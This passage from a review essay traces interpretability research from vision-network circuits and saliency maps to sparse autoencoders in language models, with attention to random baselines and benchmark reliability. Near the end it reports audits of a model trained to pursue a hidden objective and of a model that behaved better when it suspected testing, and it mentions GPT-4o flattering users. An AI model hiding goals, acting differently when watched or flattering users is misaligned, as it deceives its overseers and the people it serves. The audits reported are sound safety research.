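These circuits are small only relative to the whole network. If a connection means a single weight, 5 per cent of AlexNet's 60 million weights is still 3 million. The searches identify which connections are sufficient, but they don't explain what those connections compute.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gets closer to readable circuits by using autoencoder features instead of raw connections. It scores the link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ as

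$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the class's logit minus the average logit, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. If $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 2 to the logit, the score is 3. The search starts at the last layer and works backwards, keeping the features with the strongest links to those it has already chosen.

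The team tested the links by removing a circuit's features in one layer and measuring the activations of its later features. These fell by 54.5 per cent on average in the main network, compared with 35.6 per cent for random circuits. The links are real, but the effect is only moderately larger than for random circuits.

A test on shortcuts was more impressive. For a photograph of a freight car, the circuit included features for containers, wheels and graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. The team used one image per class to find a shortcut feature like graffiti in each of seven classes, then removed it. The network became better at telling real members of the class from images that contained only the shortcut, and its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A circuit found from one image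 thus correctly predicted behaviour on many others. However, the researchers chose classes with known shortcuts, so they knew roughly what to look for.

This method averages each feature over all positions in the image, which keeps the circuits small but discards the kind of spatial layout that made the curve and car circuits interesting.

The claim about circuits is well supported for curves. For later layers, researchers have tested the readable circuits much less. Automatically extracted circuits perform well there, but nobody has interpreted them in full. Neither kind shows that people could explain a whole network by adding up its circuits.

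### The same features in other networks and in brains

As evidence that features recur across networks, Olah and colleagues cited curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, and similar low-level features in networks trained on the Places dataset. They knew earlier researchers had found highly correlated units in different networks, but did not consider this decisive. A unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies would be strongly correlated on ImageNet, where so many of the furry things are dogs, but a photograph of a fur coat would activate only the fur unit. Proper evidence would require running the full set of tests on each network and then comparing the weights.

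The curve units respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and this odd detail makes coincidence less likely. Cammarata and colleagues found it in many networks, including ones trained on Places, but have no settled explanation. They also mention a neuron in a macaque's visual area V4 for which a similar synthesis method produced a round shape with lines pointing outwards, though they call this weak evidence.

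Vision transformers are a harder test because their design is so different. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found curve features for all angles in one of these networks and traced the circuit behind a feature for the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts fed a line detector, lines fed a simple curve detector, and lines and curves together fed the final feature. InceptionV1 builds its curves in much the same order. This is the most direct evidence so far that circuits recur as well as features, but it is only one example.

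*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) acknowledges that neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animals long before anyone looked for them in InceptionV1. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* found units whose responses to shape resemble those of V4 neurons. Its reviewers were divided, and one view among them was that the study merely confirmed that layered networks, biological or artificial, come to represent similar structure in natural images.

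High-low frequency detectors are a better test, because researchers described them in artificial networks first. These units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that some neuroscientists thought brains might contain such detectors, and that finding them there would be extremely strong evidence for their claim. In 2023, Ding and colleagues reported similar cells in the visual cortex of mice.

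That is fairly strong evidence that simple features in early layers recur. It doesn't show that the cells in mice are wired like the units in InceptionV1, and it provides little evidence about later features, such as those for cars and dog heads. Some of those will differ simply because the training data differ.

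## Why the early claims spread and how the methods reached language models

Many of the tests that weakened the early claims were easy to run. In 2014, anyone with a trained network could have replaced its weights with random numbers and looked at the heat maps again. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos, who had both studied class-selective units, tried to explain why researchers so often skipped such checks. They thought the field relied too much on intuition, with researchers trusting a picture or label that made sense to them without first saying what result would prove them wrong.

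### Pictures that feel like explanations

A striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it describes the network. Saliency maps can do this because gradient-based maps tend to emphasise edges, which also attract the human eye, so a map often marks what a person would have marked anyway. Leavitt and Morcos write that these methods "provided the answer we wanted to hear".

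Synthesised images can also mislead by being atypical, as in an example they take from Huszár. Suppose a unit measures how probable an image is as random static. Feature visualization would return a flat grey square, because grey is the most probable value for every pixel, but real static looks nothing like that. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every actual sequence has around 60. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so typical static lies about $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388, standard deviations from the grey square.

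Choosing which units to show can also make a layer look more interpretable than it is. If one random direction in twenty seems to have a theme by chance, a layer of 256 contains about 13 of them, enough to fill a figure. Leavitt and Morcos compare browsing such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they expect in an inkblot. In AlexNet's fifth layer, annotators saw object parts far more often in the most influential units than in the layer as a whole. Selection doesn't fully explain why units looked interpretable, though, since people found the units picked for the 2017 article on feature visualization no easier to interpret than randomly chosen ones.

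### How long the controls took

The delay between a claim and its first serious comparison was often several years.

| Method or claim | First appeared | Compared with a control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images synthesised for a unit | June 2009 | 2020, with real photographs | about 11 years |
| Gradient saliency maps | December 2013 | October 2018, with random weights | nearly 5 years |
| Object detectors | December 2014 | 2017, with random directions | 2 to 3 years |
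| Concept vectors | 2017 | 2017, with random pictures | none |

Counting 11 years is a little unfair, because the networks of 2009 were tiny. Counting from the 2017 method gives three years. Saliency maps also had critics before 2018. Leavitt and Morcos cite papers from 2016 and 2017 that criticized the lack of baselines, and a 2017 experiment in which the maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. But concept vectors had a control from the start, so the delays weren't inevitable.

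Researchers in other fields began using saliency methods before the tests were published. Of the nine medical-imaging papers that Leavitt and Morcos list as applications of these methods, five date from 2016 or 2017. Guided backpropagation failed in 2018, but researchers were still including it in comparisons in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Those comparisons were tests of the methods, so they are weak evidence of how many people still relied on its maps.

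### From a vague claim to a testable one

Leavitt and Morcos give four recommendations, none of which they present as new:

- State a specific hypothesis that an experiment could refute.
- Be more suspicious of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and show where the example falls among all the others.
- Measure the effect instead of inspecting it by eye.
- If a method is meant to inform people, test whether it does.

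They illustrate the first of these by improving one hypothesis in steps. It begins as "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN means deep neural network). Nobody could refute this, because nobody can say what a network without such a foundation would look like. The wording is uncomfortably close to the claim in *Zoom In*, from the same year, that features are the "fundamental unit" of neural networks. A slightly better version predicts that researchers will find feature-selective neurons, but they would find some by chance in almost any network. A still better version predicts that removing such neurons lowers accuracy.

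The strongest version of the hypothesis that single curve neurons matter predicts that removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective it is. For example, if removing a neuron with a selectivity of 0.2 lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, removing one with a selectivity of 0.4 should lower it by about 6, and a drop of only 3 would count against the hypothesis. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a "curve" direction should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

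This is a great improvement, but the test could still miss a neuron that detects curves. A second curve neuron might take over when the first is removed, as in the example of two units that both respond to beds, and the loss would then be close to zero. Leavitt and Morcos also draw a stronger conclusion about single neurons than their evidence supports. Their experiments support the suggestion that class selectivity may be a "red herring", but they go on to advise researchers to focus on properties that exist across neurons. A single neuron can be useful without being selective for one class, for example by detecting a curve that many classes share.

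### From image networks to language models

The people behind the circuits work took it to language models within about a year. Chris Olah had started the research at Google and continued it at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues published the circuits articles in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of them then moved to Anthropic, an AI company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they decided to apply the approach to language and soon found a few neurons they could interpret, but that most neurons responded to a jumble of words and concepts. He says this blocked progress until sparse autoencoders offered a way around it.

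When Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were the wrong components to study in a language model, it began with a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. This example helped to justify using autoencoders instead, so much of the later research on them started from an interpretation of one neuron in an image network.

Researchers from other image projects made the same move. David Bau, who led Network Dissection, helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. He also co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), as did Martin Wattenberg, who worked on concept vectors, and Stephen Casper, who worked on *Frivolous Units*.

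But a separate research community was already studying language networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it back to at least 2016. It held its first dedicated workshop, BlackBoxNLP, in 2018 and had its own track at the field's main conference by 2020. It had also run into the problem of missing controls. In 2018, the same year as the saliency tests with random weights, language researchers found that probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

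The newcomers often missed this work. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, and popular guides to their field dated the start of language-model research to 2021 or 2022. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackBoxNLP, complained that one paper ignored about five years of directly relevant research. The newcomers may have missed it partly because machine-learning researchers had long treated language as a mere application. At a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers mentioned the main computer-vision conference as mentioned any of the main language conferences.

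Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which were losing credibility. The distinction didn't last, and gradient-based attribution is now a standard tool of mechanistic research. Because the label attracts students and grants, many language researchers have adopted it for work much like what they did before, and it often reflects a researcher's social circle more than their method.

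Davies and Khakzar argue that large general-purpose models shifted researchers' question from why a network gave a certain answer to what it had learned. They compare saliency maps to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only stimuli and responses, and the study of a network's internals to the cognitive revolution that followed. Their account groups research by what it studies, so Network Dissection and the older language community's probes belong with autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead separate the two communities, even where their methods match.

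The dates support Saphra and Wiegreffe on one point. Language researchers were already looking inside recurrent networks in 2016, before large general-purpose models existed, so those models can't be the whole reason for the change. But Davies and Khakzar's grouping makes it easier to see which mistakes might carry over. They note that people usually name an autoencoder's features by finding a common theme in the inputs that activate each one most. Crowd workers named the "object detectors" of 2014 in much the same way.

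### Whether the pattern is repeating

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that the pursuit of mechanistic interpretability was misguided. Their list of examples runs from feature visualization and saliency maps through two studies of language models to sparse autoencoders. They write that each caused excitement but none held up, so the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The deeper obstacle, they think, is that a large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte. Such an explanation has to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

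That is a good argument against short explanations of a whole model, but it doesn't rule out useful partial ones, such as "this network recognises wolves by the snow". They also oversimplify the history by treating saliency maps as a single method whose results stayed the same when the weights were randomised, although the plain gradient's maps did change. They have a stake in the alternative they recommend, representation engineering, because they have used it themselves. It is closely related to concept vectors, since it looks for patterns across many neurons.

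Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, see the same pattern but draw a more hopeful conclusion. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance results. According to Méloux and colleagues, saliency maps, probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The salmon study contributed to a broad re-examination of statistics in neuroscience, and they want a similar one in interpretability, with every explanation treated as an uncertain estimate and tested against specific alternatives.

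In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it was deprioritising its basic work on sparse autoencoders, which it called "fundamental SAE research". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that this was partly because autoencoders had done worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team thought the field had over-invested in autoencoders but still found them useful for exploring data and debugging. Hendrycks and Hiscott open with a broader claim, that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability.

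Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might lose that comparison, so the result didn't show that autoencoders fail to find the right concepts. Marks thought a win for an ordinary baseline usually shows that the task didn't need interpretability. A member of the team replied that the team had based its decision on several failures, and that if autoencoders were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Both points seem right, since one loss proves little about the method, but years of work should have produced more successes.

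By December 2025 the broader description had become accurate. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing what a better score would allow anyone to do. They now recommend choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, which is close to the advice Leavitt and Morcos gave in 2020.

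Anthropic took the opposite course. In April 2025 Amodei predicted that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and said the company aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Unlike much of the early work, this goal has a date by which it can be checked. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field on its record of improving models, beginning with Zeiler and Fergus, who used their visualizations to design a better ImageNet classifier. But Potts concedes that he has no success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals gave a warning.

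Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who was giving his own opinion, defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks the field can measure its progress, for example by replacing a network's activations with ones predicted from an explanation and checking whether performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao thinks few people want to write a paper that meets a stricter standard, because it may look no more impressive than the last one. One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, since a model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind, and that anything less is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

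In October 2026, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and others had misread the evidence that convinced them neurons were tangled. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also reports that in newer architectures of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in InceptionV1. He calls this a working hypothesis.

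The essay met a familiar mix of praise and doubt. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Potts, though optimistic about the field, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

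The controls came much faster this time. On 10 November, Cammarata's employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). This companion study of language models includes random directions as a baseline, but Cammarata is one of its authors, so it isn't an independent check. Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, re-examined three standard objections to studying single neurons, partly by switching neurons off.

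## The same tests applied to language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists, called activations, and the last layer predicts the next token. Researchers look for meaningful units and directions in the activations much as they do in image networks, except that each position is a place in a text rather than in an image.

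### Probes and attention weights

Language researchers developed some of their own controls long before sparse autoencoders. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced one for probes that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. They gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels, which it could learn only by memorising words. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 on the arbitrary labels, memorisation could account for most of its success, but it is a much weaker explanation if the second score is 70.

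A similar dispute arose in 2019 over attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word of a text. They look like a heat map of the words that mattered. Jain and Wallace showed that in many text classifiers they could swap the weights for very different ones and get almost the same answer, and concluded that attention doesn't explain the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights chosen to suit one example after training don't give an alternative explanation of the network. They also trained a version of the network with all the attention weights held equal. On some datasets it did about as well as the original, so there was little for attention to explain.

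Méloux and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong without controls. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT, an early Google language model, with entirely random weights, and looked for activation patterns that correlate with whether the review is positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, though a standard correction for the number of comparisons would remove them. The correction wouldn't affect their other result, that a probe beat chance on the same random activations. The probe presumably worked because the activations still carry information about which words a sentence contains, even when the weights are random.

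They propose also running the whole analysis on several randomized copies of the network. The probability that the trained network beats all of 20 copies by luck is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. The choice of copy matters because comparison with a copy that keeps the trained word vectors tests only the effect of training the other weights, while comparison with a fully randomized copy tests the effect of all the training.

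### Random networks

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic ran the language-model version of the 2018 randomization test in one of their first papers on sparse autoencoders. They used automatic interpretability scores, for which a language model writes a short description of a feature from texts that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other texts. The scores clearly separated a trained network from a random one, but the network had only one layer.

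*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison of trained and random networks on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained autoencoders on both versions, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder for interpretability. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, as in 2023. In the largest, the scores overlapped.

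A further control, meant as a lower baseline, fed the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token. Scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that the high scores depend on each token having a consistent vector. In an ordinary random network, the word "dog" gets a meaningless vector, but it gets the same one each time. An autoencoder can find a direction for that vector, and "the word dog" then correctly describes the feature and predicts its activity very well, even though the feature has nothing to do with training.

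Heap and colleagues found some support for this by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it falls equally on eight. It stayed low in random networks, where features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, but rose with depth in trained networks. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

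The paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title instead identifies the metrics as the problem, which seems right. In a forum thread about the finding, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that several interpretability researchers hold much the same view. They consider the results valid but think the scoring procedure partly explains them.

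*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for autoencoders, also compares a trained network with a random one, using a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The automatic interpretability score was again only slightly higher for the trained network. Most of the tests that use labelled concepts showed a much larger difference. One of these is sparse probing, in which a classifier may use only a few features to identify, for example, a person's profession or the topic of a news story. On these tests, autoencoders trained on the random network did about as well as the raw activations, or worse.

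A probe given all the activations, without an autoencoder, was right 94 per cent of the time on the trained network and 84 per cent on the random one. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without a random-network baseline. Some of the tasks, such as telling languages apart, need little more than the words themselves.

One SAEBench measure even gave the random network a better score. It removes the features tied to one class and checks whether a probe for that class loses accuracy while probes for other classes don't. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the probes on the random network started from a much lower accuracy.

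The clearest difference between trained and random models comes from chess. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study of a model trained on transcripts of chess games, where researchers know the true board position at every move. They selected autoencoder features that reliably indicated a piece on a square and used them to rebuild the board in new games. The score was 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for a random one. Probes trained directly on the board positions reached 0.98, so the autoencoders had missed some of the board information in the model.

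Even this test needed a further control, because pieces that hadn't moved inflated the score. In the model's first layers, where probes find little information about the board, the features scored 0.52, but only 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares. Heap and colleagues doubt that the chess results apply much to language, where useful concepts tend to be rare and therefore easier for a sparse method to find, whether or not the model has been trained. But the comparison does show that a random network stops looking interpretable once the task requires information that isn't apparent in the raw text.

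### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized the autoencoder. They trained three handicapped versions:

- one with random directions that never change
- one whose directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points
- one with a random encoder (the part that decides when each feature is active), which can learn only the threshold for each feature and its direction

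These baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The editing test checks whether changing a few features can make the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French.

Each headline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure, and no single baseline did well on everything. These are the results for one popular design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 model:

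| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing tasks. When probing uses five features, the version described as matching full training on editing achieves only 64 per cent of the fully trained version's margin over that score. "Match" is also too strong because full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-feature probing and editing across all the models and layers. At the two other layers tested, editing scores were close to 0.5 for every version, trained or not, so little can be learned about editing from those comparisons.

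The baseline with near-random directions is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Every feature in this baseline can therefore be much more similar to a real feature than a random direction would typically be.

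Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. A limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to another direction, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The directions' freedom to move therefore can't explain most of the scores. A better explanation may be that the encoder is free to learn in both of these baselines, and that interpretability and probing depend on when a feature is active, not on its direction. Interpretability was visibly lower when the encoder was randomized. Only about 30 per cent of those features scored above 0.7, while the average with full training was 0.90.

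The team calls its findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". A summary on the Hugging Face page for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* more bluntly described the autoencoders as "barely better than random baselines". The evidence supports the team's milder wording. Shi and colleagues point to a more specific test, in which researchers edit a few features to control how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". An autoencoder with random directions did much worse on this test than a trained one.

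Real activations come with no list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with the directions serving as the true features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active features only on average over a batch, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

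The team thinks this large difference between two very similar designs does not hold for real models, because on Gemma's activations the handicapped versions of TopK also came close to the trained one. This inference is shaky because it relies on scores that the rest of the paper gives reasons to distrust. On a separate synthetic benchmark with related and nested features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

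Other baselines are now appearing. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary directly from the weights that turn a model's final activations into scores for the next token. The dictionary needs no further training and no text, yet on sparse probing it kept 92 to 100 per cent of a trained autoencoder's margin over chance. The weights were learned when the language model was trained, so this baseline isn't random, but the result suggests that training an autoencoder adds little on this test. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares dictionaries trained from different random seeds. With limited computing power, the autoencoders could seem to have finished learning to reconstruct the activations when their directions matched across seeds barely more than those of random dictionaries.

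### Top examples and written explanations

Researchers have named neurons in language models almost the same way they named units in convolutional networks, after the inputs that activate them most, a method that made one AlexNet unit look like a monarch butterfly detector. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a clear theme, but sentences from a different dataset suggested a different theme for the same neuron. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that such neurons may be polysemantic, so that each dataset brings out a different meaning.

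Two years later, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. Huang and colleagues tested the precision and recall of these explanations. Even those with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and interventions gave little evidence that the neurons had the effects the explanations implied. Psychologists had made the same criticism of image networks in 2020.

Autoencoder features can also have poor recall because training favours activating few of them at once. If one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for a particular word that starts with S, activating both on that word is redundant, and the autoencoder may learn not to activate the general one there. Karvonen and colleagues call this absorption, and describe how a feature for words starting with S might activate on 95 per cent of them but miss an arbitrary 5 per cent. A list of the feature's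 top examples would not reveal the problem, because the feature does not activate on the words it misses. SAEBench measures absorption directly, and in most autoencoder designs absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows.

Automatic scoring has improved since 2021, and the usual tests now include weak activations and random texts as well as the strongest examples. But as with the aeroplane unit, a description can still score too high when the feature is rare. Korznikov and colleagues score each description on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. If a description classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly but the feature is active in only one text in 1,000, fewer than 1 per cent of the texts it picks out will activate the feature. Real descriptions may do better, because a random text is usually easy to rule out, but a score of 0.90 doesn't show whether they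 do.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by including near misses, texts that use a related word in the wrong sense. Jørgensen and Hansen match features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and score each match with a combination of precision and recall adjusted for how rare the tag is.

### Simple methods as competitors

Image researchers rarely asked whether someone could get the same result without interpretability, and researchers working on autoencoders also left the question until fairly late. AxBench asked it on a large scale. For each of its tasks, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts and tested whether a method could detect the concept in a text or steer a Gemma model into writing about it. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is

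$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which punishes a failure on any one of them. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. A method that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the simplest methods was among the best. It subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the difference as a direction. Autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

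The concepts came from published descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, which could hurt the autoencoders as well as favour them. If a description is wrong, the autoencoder has to steer towards a concept that its feature never represented, while the other methods learn from fresh examples of the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by relabelling the features with the Stack Exchange tags, keeping the best matches and choosing a separate steering strength for each. Autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not to prompting. So bad labels explain a good part of the poor result. But relabelling requires the labelled data that autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary, and because only the best matches were kept, the test gives little evidence about concepts that no feature matches well.

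Sparse probing gave a similar result. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2025 comparison in which Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder features in four conditions where they might help a classifier: very little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average in all four, although autoencoders did better on some individual datasets. Sam Marks's objection to Google DeepMind's comparison applies here too, but supporters of autoencoders then need another way to show that autoencoders find the directions the model uses.

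Some of the benchmarks used to evaluate sparse autoencoders have proved unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench measures by rerunning them with different random seeds, following them through training and trying them on synthetic data. Two of them can fall as an autoencoder trains, which would mean that an untrained one is better. One of the two ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other measures were noisier than people had assumed. When Chanin compared four variants of the same design, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For many of the rest, which variant scored highest depended on the seed. The need for repeated training runs was already known, as Hooker and colleagues had averaged over them in 2018.

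### Interventions

Early on, language-model researchers began testing components by changing them, and they ran into the same redundancy problem seen in image networks. Méloux and colleagues cite work on the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model make up for a removed component.

Interventions have also identified features that don't matter to a model's behaviour. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, the direction with the most variance at one location in a model had no effect on its behaviour beyond the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features to represent that direction, while a version trained to preserve the model's output used two.

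The more encouraging results come from comparing an intervention with a serious alternative. In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues looked for the parts of a small Pythia model that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 autoencoder features explained most of the behaviour, while it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The advantage is large, but the circuits the team interpreted were smaller and preserved only 21% of the behaviour. The model also broke down when the team removed the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

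In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported an experiment that did not use an autoencoder. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed the direction in which a small change to the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaged over many texts. They then split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, the new concept appeared there in 5 per cent of trials.

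The remainder makes a good baseline, and the result is a reason not to judge a method by how much variance it explains. The result is somewhat less surprising than it looks, because the team had defined the directions by their effect on the output. Shi and colleagues know of no replication, and the models are not public.

A stricter kind of ablation guards against redundancy by removing the supposedly unimportant parts together, in whatever combination does the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues used it in 2026 to train a method that splits a model's weights into simple components. The method only partly passes this test, because after 320 steps of searching they could still find combinations of "unimportant" components whose removal drastically changed the model's output. They published this failure along with the method. Anthropic's researchers also reported the limits of their circuit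 diagrams for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they said gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Few of the early papers on image networks included a comparable figure.

Laboratories have also begun to use these methods in audits. In March 2025 Anthropic published an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using a mixture of autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches through the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model from outside, failed. Autoencoders were evidently useful, but the exercise doesn't show that they were necessary, since other methods also worked.

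The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release in September 2025, is a better case for examining a model's internals. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Transcripts of the unmodified model could suggest this dependence, but they couldn't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.
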